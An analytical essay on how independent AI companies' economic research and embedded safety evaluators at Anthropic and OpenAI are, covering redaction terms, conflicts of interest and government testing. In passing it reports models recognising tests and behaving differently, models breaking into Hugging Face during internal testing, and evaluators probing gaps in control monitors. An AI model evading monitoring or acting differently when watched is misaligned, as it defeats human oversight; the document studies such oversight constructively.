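The team's position within the company may matter more than any single memo. The economic researchers had been part of Brundage's team, which OpenAI disbanded when he left (Fortune, 2024). According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, WIRED found that Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who is known for his skill at damage control. An executive responsible for the company's political standing has reason to worry about a paper on layoffs, even if he never interferes with one.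 Anthropic reduces this conflict by keeping its institute separate from its Public Policy team, though both still belong to the company.

In OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”*, the economics team lists layoffs, the distribution of economic power and self-improving AI among its subjects. So the team can name difficult subjects in public. It explains how it chooses research questions but doesn't say who approves its findings.

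### The professors who joined Anthropic and Google

In 2026, Anthropic hired the economists Anton Korinek and Chad Jones, and Google hired Alex Imas. All three had already published on the possible economic benefits of very advanced AI and are on leave from their universities. Jones, a Stanford professor, joined on June 30 to study AI and economic growth, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). In July the US Federal Reserve named him to a task force on AI. Anthropic told Tiku that he serves on it as an independent expert.

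The companies can offer researchers not only data and computing power but also better pay and perhaps shares, which give a researcher a personal stake in the company's success. 新智元 reports that Dario Amodei has warned Anthropic's staff that more and more people are joining for the money instead of the mission.

Soumaya Keynes (2026), in *هل يسقط الاقتصاديون في فخ «المال والبيانات»؟*, a Financial Times column published in Arabic by Al Bayan, writes that companies benefit because a respected economist's analysis of exclusive data attracts far more press coverage than a promotional press release. After Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, published figures on what businesses spend on AI, start-ups flooded him with requests for advice on setting up their own economics teams. Keynes thinks the large AI companies want not only publicity but also to bring evidence into the debate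 about their technology. A Google researcher described the work to her as part of the company's social responsibility.

Molly Kinder, a former Brookings researcher who now runs an organisation studying AI's effects on workers, expects the new recruits to push their employers to release more data. But she told Tiku that few economists both know the technology well and have the public's trust, and she worries about what the public loses if the recruits can't speak freely.

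Brad Carson is much more pessimistic. He is a former university president who chairs a political fundraising group backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI companies. He compared the new recruits to scientists at Exxon, who he said couldn't write whatever they wanted about climate change. He also said that former academics had sent him policy papers their new employers wouldn't let them publish. That allegation is more specific than anything in the reports about OpenAI, but nobody can check it because he wouldn't name the companies.

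The companies' replies only partly answer these concerns. Google's spokesperson said that decision makers need more research and data, but that would be true even if Google withheld unwelcome findings. Chatterji has argued that his team's quick publishing helps people act while they still have time to make decisions. This is a good argument for speed, but it is in tension with Kwon's wish for researchers to build solutions too.

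Jack Clark of Anthropic said on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast that technology companies had usually told only optimistic stories about what they built, and that social media had shown why this doesn't work (*Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, transcribed by The Transcript Desk). He said his institute would report the negatives too. But when the hosts asked whether AI researchers should decide what the public learns, he said they shouldn't do so alone and that the law should eventually require disclosure.

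Some evidence suggests that company economists can still speak in public. In July, Korinek and Cunningham, who had by then moved from OpenAI to METR, helped organise a statement calling for urgent preparation for AI's economic effects. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists sixteen Nobel laureates among the signatories. But Platformer reported that executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed, so the statement can't have been very unwelcome to Korinek's employer.

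In September, Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, told a Harvard audience that he expected AI to widen inequality, because the people adopting it tend to earn more. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) reported that he also wants to help the company understand where its commercial interests conflict with the public benefit. An analysis of one such conflict that included the company's decision would be much better evidence of independence than a general forecast.

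Several economists told Keynes that conflicts of interest were manageable, partly because many company researchers are on loan from universities and want to protect their reputations. A professor on leave can resign more easily than someone with no other job, but one who resigns over a blocked paper would normally have to leave the data behind, and can't publish the finding without it.

### How a job offer can influence people who never get one

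Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, thinks companies can narrow the work of researchers they neither hire nor pay. Speaking to Tiku from his former office at MIT, he said that most people on that floor had some idea of a future working for Anthropic. A student with that hope might avoid a subject the company dislikes, or soften a policy recommendation, without being asked.

A company could influence many more people than it hires. If it hires two students a year from a department of 50, but 25 would like to work there, it may influence 23 people it will never employ. None of them has a payment to declare. Bak-Coleman and colleagues' search for industry ties in social media research couldn't have found this influence.

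Casper wrote in May that he would never work for a Big Tech company. He was responding to a friend on Capitol Hill who claimed that lawmakers prefer to hear from experts with some industry affiliation. If that preference is common, even researchers who don't care about the salary have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

Casper's evidence is his impression of one group of colleagues. The influence also needn't make research more favourable to AI. Anthropic hires many people who worry about dangerous AI, so an alarming paper might help a student get a job there. Students may be more likely to neglect subjects the company has little interest in, such as the pay of data workers. Similarly, Keynes cites a study of an earlier technology boom which found that European papers using data from online platforms paid disproportionate attention to consumers, compared with subjects such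 as workers' rights.

### When bad news is good publicity

The companies' best defence is that they do publish bad news, but investors can also read a warning that AI could take millions of jobs as a claim that AI can do those jobs. Anthropic evidently didn't think hard questions about AI would drive customers away. In July, it launched an advertising campaign in which it said it "invites hard questions". One commercial opened with a burning house and the voices of people asking whether they could trust AI and what would happen if it took almost all the jobs.

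Warnings can also hurt the company that publishes them, because they may lead to regulation. But David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its favour, according to eWeek. His accusation is hard to test, because Anthropic would give much the same warnings if it sincerely believed them.

A more informative test is whether a finding would make someone less willing to buy the company's product. A finding that the product doesn't save staff any time probably would, but a finding that AI is dangerously powerful might not. Two well-known cases give different results on this test.

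### Anthropic's trial of AI and learning

Keynes asks whether AI companies would be as eager to support researchers who warn that AI reduces investment in skills as those who expect it to help entrepreneurs. Anthropic had published a related warning in January. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. Shen did the work through Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Tamkin is an Anthropic researcher.

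The researchers recruited 52 programmers who used the Python language every week but had never used Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant, which could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%. Shen and Tamkin report a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need when they check code written by AI. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

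Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of participants' screens. Twelve people relied on the assistant to write or fix their code, and they averaged less than 40% on the quiz. Another twelve asked the assistant for explanations or questioned it about concepts, and they averaged 65% or more. The researchers didn't assign these approaches at random, so people who learn quickly may have asked better questions. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone would remember a month later.

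The result was unwelcome for a company that sells a coding agent to employers. The small time saving may have been as awkward as the quiz scores, because Anthropic had earlier estimated from usage data that AI could speed up some tasks by 80%. Anthropic says the results differ because the earlier research looked at work people already knew how to do, while the trial participants were learning something new.

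Several details made the finding easier for Anthropic to publish. The assistant used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, so the trial didn't directly test whether Claude harms learning. The results also suggested that people should use AI differently, which is much better for sales than advice to use it less. Anthropic mentioned learning modes in Claude Code and ChatGPT that are meant to help people learn.

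It was still a real concession, since Anthropic could have said nothing and few people would have known what it had left out.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. The company counted users active in a given week and, separately, the messages they sent.

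| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, any suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These small percentages represent many people, since 0.15% of every 100 million users is 150,000. Some users appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once.

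OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to measure. Suppose that 50 of every 100,000 users are planning suicide, and a detector finds them all but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It would flag about 150 of the 100,000, or 0.15%, and two-thirds would be false alarms. A detector can also miss people. OpenAI had previously written that its system for blocking harmful content sometimes failed because it rated messages as less serious than they were.

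OpenAI could have kept the figures private, and publishing them gave critics a number to quote. But the subject was already public. Denver7's report on the figures linked to a story about a family suing over ChatGPT's role in a boy's death. OpenAI also released the figures in an announcement that it had made ChatGPT safer, estimating that the latest model gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards in these areas.

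The most damaging figure in the announcement was that the version of GPT-5 OpenAI had just replaced met the company's standards only 27% of the time on a set of deliberately difficult mental health conversations, compared with 92% for the new version. OpenAI cautioned that these tests don't represent ordinary use. Even so, the 27% figure would have been more useful to customers while the older version was still the default than after its replacement, when it served as evidence of progress.

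Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found smaller improvements, of 39% to 52%. They agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of ratings. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both figures, though it wrote the standards itself.

The estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone's distress worse, which is probably what OpenAI would least like to find. They count people who show signs of distress, many of whom would have been distressed anyway.

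### How companies could protect unwelcome research

A few published unwelcome findings can't show how much a company holds back. A company's researchers might finish 20 studies, half of them unwelcome, and the company might publish nine of the welcome ones and three of the unwelcome ones. Readers would see 12 studies, a quarter of them unwelcome, and might well be impressed by the company's honesty. They would need to know about the eight unpublished studies to see that half of all the results were unwelcome.

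Registering a study's plan in advance makes unwelcome findings harder to hide. Shen and Tamkin did so for their trial, including how they would mark the quiz. If a registration is public from the start, outsiders can ask what happened when no paper follows. McCrory's team published in advance its method for measuring AI's disruption of the labour market, and he told Keynes that committing to it would stop the company from hiding bad results. It would make a change of method easier to notice, but the company would still have to keep publishing the figures.

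Registration works less well for usage data, because researchers can look through the logs before registering a plan. A contractual right to publish would protect staff better. The company could have 30 days, for example, to object on grounds of privacy, security or factual error, and could publish a reply if it disagreed with the conclusions. Anthropic has already made a similar commitment to outsiders by promising not to veto or delay findings from its wellbeing grants, and it could promise its own economists the same.

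A log of shelved studies would cover work that never reached a draft. The company would enter each project at the start and give a reason if it later stopped the work. Some entries would reveal trade secrets or security flaws, so an outside board might have to hold those in confidence. The board would also need the log to learn which studies exist, because its members, like the academics who worked with Meta, would have to know what to ask for.

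| Protection | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans fixed in advance | Skills trial; method for measuring job disruption | Trial with MIT | None known |
| Staff right to publish | None known | None known | None known |
| Log of shelved studies | None known | None known | None known |
| Outside advice or oversight | Long-Term Benefit Trust; economic advisory council | None known for economic research | Three outside advisers |

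Anthropic has a ten-member economic advisory council, according to *The Companies Disrupting Your Job Are Now Proposing Rules to Protect It*. Neither the council nor Google's advisers are known to have the power to release a study their company wants to withhold. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is better placed to intervene because its trustees are independent of management. Anthropic could let researchers take a blocked paper directly to them.

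A strict duty to publish might lead managers to commission fewer risky studies. Reuel and colleagues' interviews suggest that companies would sometimes rather report nothing about the environment than look bad, and the duty could spread that habit to other subjects. Companies could reduce this risk by giving their research teams a fixed budget for several years and letting them choose some of the questions themselves. An economist who wanted to study graduate hiring could then start without persuading the manager who sells the coding agent.

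## Can outside evaluators working inside a developer be independent?

Outside evaluators who work inside a developer can reach their own conclusions, but they depend on the company for access and often for permission to publish their evidence. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who are supposed to have nearly the same access as an employee. Because these evaluators have another employer, the developer can't fire them for an unwelcome report, as it could its own researchers, but it can decline to invite them again.

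### Why evaluators want to work inside

Most third-party evaluators have worked from outside the company, sending questions to a nearly finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) identifies three limits of this approach. A model can cause harm long before release, while only its developer is using it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and what staff do when they see something worrying. Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

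Apollo argues that tests of a final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in saying this, since it was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But the facts support its argument: OpenAI was testing the models internally when they broke into Hugging Face.

Evaluators have worked inside AI companies on a small scale. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research organisation GovAI, describes the first case. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't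 question the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues think a company can show visitors sensitive systems in its own offices more safely than it can send copies elsewhere. Evaluators on site can also ask the person who built a system about surprising results face to face. But they may come across trade secrets, or improprieties that could lead to legal action against the company, and they take up employees' time. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production, where companies have similar worries.

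### The September pledges and the White House Accord

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators such as METR. The evaluators would verify that the company was following its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trained its models and the finished products. Amodei said Anthropic would give this access whether or not other companies did. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge in full.

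OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise on September 12. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but did not commit their companies to particular terms.

On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the accord has four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits, and the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

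Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) summarises the Accord's section on outside assessment as a pledge to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". That is much looser than what Amodei and Altman had offered. Under this wording, a company could hire an auditor to check its paperwork once a year and never give anyone outside access to an unreleased model. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

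The word "independent" also means little unless somebody decides who qualifies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a giant loophole in the deal and asked who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, though Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule requiring them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving employee-like access to a six-person team from METR. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Anthropic supplied the team with equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require the team to redact some sensitive information but, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), can't veto its findings. Anthropic is also working on more limited terms with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and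 the consulting firm Accenture.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations a month later. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model gets rewards for doing tasks well. METR can decide what to look for in that run, and the two have provisionally agreed on a later test of OpenAI's monitoring. Apollo will study whether models try to undermine their developer's control. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models as they work, will help monitor and debug training.

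| Term | METR at Anthropic | METR at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks from models and safety practices | One large training run | Whether models subvert control | OpenAI's alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training |
| Access | Employee-like | Saved versions of the model and records from the run | Selected models, data and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and records | Model internals |
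| Duration | Ongoing | Unclear | Four months | Six weeks | Unclear |
| Redaction | Some sensitive information | Confidential information | Confidential information | Trade secrets and other non-public information | Confidential information |
| Delay | None known | OpenAI can ask for one | OpenAI can ask for one | OpenAI can ask for one | OpenAI can ask for one |
| Veto | No | None known | On unconfirmed remarks by staff | On results about internal-only models | None known |
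| Payment | None for METR's first assessment, but free use of models | Unclear | Unclear | None, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Unclear |

Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it, such as an engineer's remark over lunch that the company cut a safety test short, unless it finds independent evidence or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and how it limits the findings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo also said OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

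Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the fullest terms. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request, but Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Disagreements can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

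Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. Its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

OpenAI's terms fall short of the access Altman promised. Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team can speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches them, they have to involve the company before having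 a substantive conversation.

An employee with a serious concern may therefore have to raise it in front of the company. Von Arx said that such employees "help you find your blind spots". The academics who worked with Meta had little of this help.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, called the access deep and said it covered some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

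Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements, since no one had forced OpenAI to sign them, and thought they plausibly satisfied the White House Accord. But when OpenAI presented them as meeting the Accord, it didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge, and Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the company was backing away from the pledge. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027, so OpenAI may still come closer to what Altman offered.

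The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious restriction in Transluce's agreement. Apollo argued for embedding evaluators largely because outsiders couldn't examine models before release. Transluce will be able to examine at least one unreleased model, but it can publish results only about models the public can already use. The Safety and Security Committee will learn of the unpublished results, but this will help only if its members act on them.

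### What redaction did to METR's first report

METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up shows how much a company can remove from a report even if it has no veto. METR wrote that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator would be there to see. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

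METR's staff had more freedom in practice in an earlier review, although its terms looked stricter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. But they had worked only from the company's internal risk report, so they had less confidential information to reveal. Deeper access can lead to a better-informed conclusion but make the public report less convincing, because more of the evidence has to stay confidential.

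Evaluators can usefully state which of their conclusions depend on hidden evidence, so that readers don't mistake a lack of published detail for weak research. Readers still can't check those conclusions, but another evaluator could, by reading the same private evidence and publishing its own view. The company wouldn't have to reveal anything more to the public or its competitors.

### What good terms would look like

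The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve organisations that evaluate AI or work on how to do it. In September it published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with more than 100 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The letter has five conditions:

- **Independence.** AI companies shouldn't own or govern the evaluators or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. Evaluators keep editorial control.
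- **Different viewpoints.** Each company should host several evaluators with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- **Openness.** Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as privacy, security and intellectual property.
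- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need protection from vindictive lawsuits, and funding that will continue if they criticise a company.
- **Equal access.** Evaluators should see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments can see, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

Several signatories run or work for organisations that hope to do this work, so the letter is partly a list of what evaluators want from the developers that host them. Transluce's agreement meets some of the letter's conditions, but not the one on equal access. Transluce takes no payment, controls its report and can speak to the oversight committee.

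Charnock and colleagues pose seven questions that a company and an evaluator have to settle, and recommend an answer to each.

| Question | Recommended answer |
|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of the company's own AI agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the alignment of its models |
| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents, with the same access as employees doing similar work |
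| How long do they stay? | Continuously |
| When do they assess? | All the time, with special investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection, agreed in advance |
| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious problems? | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

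Charnock and colleagues also want companies to explain any refusal of access and to publish a plan for dealing with the evaluators' recommendations. Anthropic's arrangement is closer to this model because it is ongoing. A six-week assessment can show that a company's tests were poor in December, but the company may have replaced both the tests and the models by March. Charnock and colleagues accept periodic reviews as a temporary measure where continuous assessment isn't yet possible.

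All of this concerns safety. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have given an outside economist similar access to study how its products affect jobs, although the same terms could work for such a study.

### Access doesn't guarantee evidence or action

Evaluators given an office and a company laptop may still produce nothing that settles a disputed question. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), which followed the September pledges, raises the question of how to ensure that the results are useful. An evaluator might spend a month at a company, talk to thirty people and conclude that its monitoring "appears sound". Readers would learn more from an evaluator who staged 200 known problems and reported how many the monitors caught, because another team could repeat the test a year later and compare the results. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face told TechCrunch, according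 to EconoTimes, that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes to solve this by having evaluators try to confirm or disprove the developer's specific safety claims. Apollo's work at OpenAI follows this plan and tests four claims, including that training didn't encourage models to subvert control and that monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. Claims like these are easier to disprove than a general assurance that a company takes safety seriously. But evaluators who only test the developer's claims could miss a danger the developer didn't think to cover.

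Even good evidence may not change what a company does. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers, led by Stephen Casper, who also co-wrote GovAI's paper, identified 211 adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that might point to a credible safety hazard, and 179 of these met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding.

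The 86% may include warnings that companies acted on, because a developer that quietly fixed a problem, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as having no documented response. If companies had silently dealt with half of the 154, the true share without a response would be 43%. Outsiders can't tell how many they dealt with, so the public has to judge whether evaluation works by what companies document. Governments didn't do much better. The researchers found that 40 of the 211 findings had some influence on policy, and only one case involved binding action.

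Most of those evaluators worked from outside. Embedded evaluators may have more influence because they can ask the responsible engineer in person what happened to last month's recommendation. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and METR published the results in October. Among other gaps, they found that the system hadn't covered reinforcement learning runs when the test began. The same month, OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This is the kind of specific public response that the Belfer researchers mostly failed to find.

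### The case against the evaluators

Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the research on undisclosed industry ties in social media studies, doubts that the evaluators are independent enough to deserve public trust. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he argues that most of the Forum's members belong to one small network, in which billionaires both invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support the evaluators, and people move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the money comes from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and have long worried about dangerous AI.

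One example is Page Hedley, the head of Guidelight, who signed the Forum's letter. Hedley previously worked as an adviser at OpenAI and at Longview Philanthropy, a charity linked to effective altruism. Another is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if investors in oil companies had funded the charities behind the groups that inspected those companies.

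People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, their 19-page standard for independent evaluation. In Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the standard comes in for detailed criticism:

1. It asks whether evaluation staff currently work for the company or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left, did consulting work there or have a job offer. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months.
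2. It bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but not a competitor from doing so, although an evaluator must disclose any competitor's shareholding. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now an assessor at OpenAI.
3. It is too lenient about ties through family, friends and colleagues.
4. It can't deal with evaluators' hopes of being invited back.
5. It lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

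Bak-Coleman gives two real examples of the first gap. An evaluator on METR's November assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet METR correctly answered "No" to the question about current employment. Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist didn't mention his recent job at OpenAI.

### How well does the criticism hold up?

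The complaint about job offers and past employment is convincing, and the Forum could fix the problem by adding a few lines to its checklist. But the complaint applies more to AEF-1 than to METR, because Bak-Coleman learned about the job talks from METR's own disclosures, and METR's policy is stricter than the Forum's. METR tells staff to write down every potential conflict and ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less if METR published them. Many reasonable people would trust a report less if one of its writers hoped to work for the company it assessed. METR disclosed this conflict but still let the person take part, which a stricter rule would have prevented.

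Adding more disclosure questions wouldn't be enough on its own. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues studied social media research, journals already asked about recent ties, but most of the papers with ties didn't disclose them.

Past employment can also bias people for or against a former employer. Cunningham left OpenAI amid complaints that it had become reluctant to publish unwelcome economic research, so readers might expect any bias to make him too harsh on the company, but they would still want to know that he had worked there.

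The Forum's letter is stricter about competitors than its standard is. The letter's first condition rules out evaluators that any leading AI company owns or governs, so it also excludes those controlled by a developer's rivals. It is less clear whether a minority investment, like Anthropic's in Goodfire, would break that condition. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, as Bak-Coleman acknowledges, but Anthropic would presumably benefit from a critical report on OpenAI.

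Shared donors are the hardest problem to assess. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so it doesn't need a developer's fees to survive, which protects it from one kind of pressure. But the Forum's letter doesn't address donors whose wealth depends on AI companies. Nobody has shown that a donor changed a finding, but Bak-Coleman's argument is about whether the public can trust the arrangement, however honest the people in it are. A full list of donors and their AI holdings would partly answer it.

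The best evidence that these evaluators are independent is that they publish criticism of their hosts. In its May review, METR said that if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's February report, it would probably have disagreed with the company's conclusion. It also pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR published its original review alongside a later one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see what had changed. In November, METR questioned whether Anthropic had already crossed one of its own warning thresholds.

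In both reviews, though, METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was low. Readers can't tell from this agreement whether METR is independent, because a captured evaluator would also have agreed. The reviews show that METR will criticise a company's reasoning in public, but it hasn't yet had to tell the public that an Anthropic model was too dangerous to use. The conclusion would be more convincing if a second evaluator from outside METR's circle had the same access and agreed. Accenture's staff may have fewer friends in AI safety, but large consulting firms often earn money by helping clients adopt AI, which is also a conflict of interest.

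Evaluators' hopes of future access are also hard to regulate. Transluce will write its first report on OpenAI while the details of its larger 2027 assessment are still unsettled. METR relies on Anthropic for usage data as well as for embedded access. Even if neither softens its findings, a company could end up with friendly evaluators by renewing only the friendliest. The Forum's letter calls for protection from lawsuits and loss of funding, but doesn't say that a company must invite its critics back. A developer could reduce the pressure by agreeing to a fixed term of several years that it could end early only for a serious breach, such as a leak.

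Gyges, writing before Anthropic announced its terms, thought no such arrangement would make METR a real check on the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges also thought METR had too few staff for the task. Above all, Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. This makes embedded evaluators different from the supervisors who work inside banks, to whom Amodei compared them, because a bank can't tell its supervisors to leave.

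## What can governments add?

Governments can add three things to research on AI: the legal power to make companies hand over information, official statistics on whole populations, and research money that doesn't come from the industry. They have used that legal power sparingly. The British and American institutes that test AI models depend on developers' consent. A European law lets researchers demand data from large platforms, but by September 2026 no researchers had obtained internal data that way.

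Anthropic's research partners and OpenAI's assessors saw only what the companies chose to show them. A law or a subpoena can force companies to disclose what they would rather keep private, and can apply equally to companies that volunteer nothing. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, predicts more congressional oversight after the November elections and tells AI companies to prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress. It also advises them to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell regulators. The threat of investigation may therefore lead companies to volunteer less.

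Official statistics include people who have never used a chatbot. Governments can require firms to answer surveys and can match the answers to tax records. They can also let outside researchers use the data they collect. The US Evidence Act, signed in 2019, requires federal agencies to share non-sensitive data for research.

Before the current company programmes began, Benesch, Geurkink and colleagues (2022) urged the White House to fund research by people independent of the technology industry, including journalists and civil society groups. They compared relying on companies' own studies to letting only carmakers test the safety of their cars. But public money doesn't guarantee independence from industry. The US National Science Foundation funded research on AI fairness jointly with Amazon, which Benesch, Geurkink and colleagues criticised, and the UK's Alignment Project also combines public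 money with contributions from AI companies.

Public funding can also disappear when a government's priorities change. In April 2025, the National Science Foundation cancelled hundreds of grants, including many for research on misinformation. A researcher who avoided company influence by relying entirely on such grants would still be subject to political influence.

### How governments get to test AI models

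The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has tested unreleased models through voluntary agreements. No known British law gives it the right to do so. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, works similarly. It signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, under an earlier name, and these gave it access to major new models before and after release. Neither body can stop a company from releasing a model.

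Neither needs a special agreement to test a model that is already on sale, as the UK institute did in its persuasion study. They can also download models whose developers have published the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. They need the developer's consent mainly for unreleased models and versions without the usual safeguards, which are often the most important to test.

When the UK institute began work in 2023, the government said it would publish only selected results and leave out proprietary, sensitive or security-related information. Withholding such information is reasonable for a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon. But if the institute publishes nothing about a model, readers can't tell whether it found no problem, found one it couldn't discuss, or never had access to it.

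Voluntary access also lets a developer decide which models to submit and how long before release. An institute that published a harsh report might get the next model a few days before launch instead of a few weeks. A developer that signs no agreement avoids early testing, even though its models may need it most.

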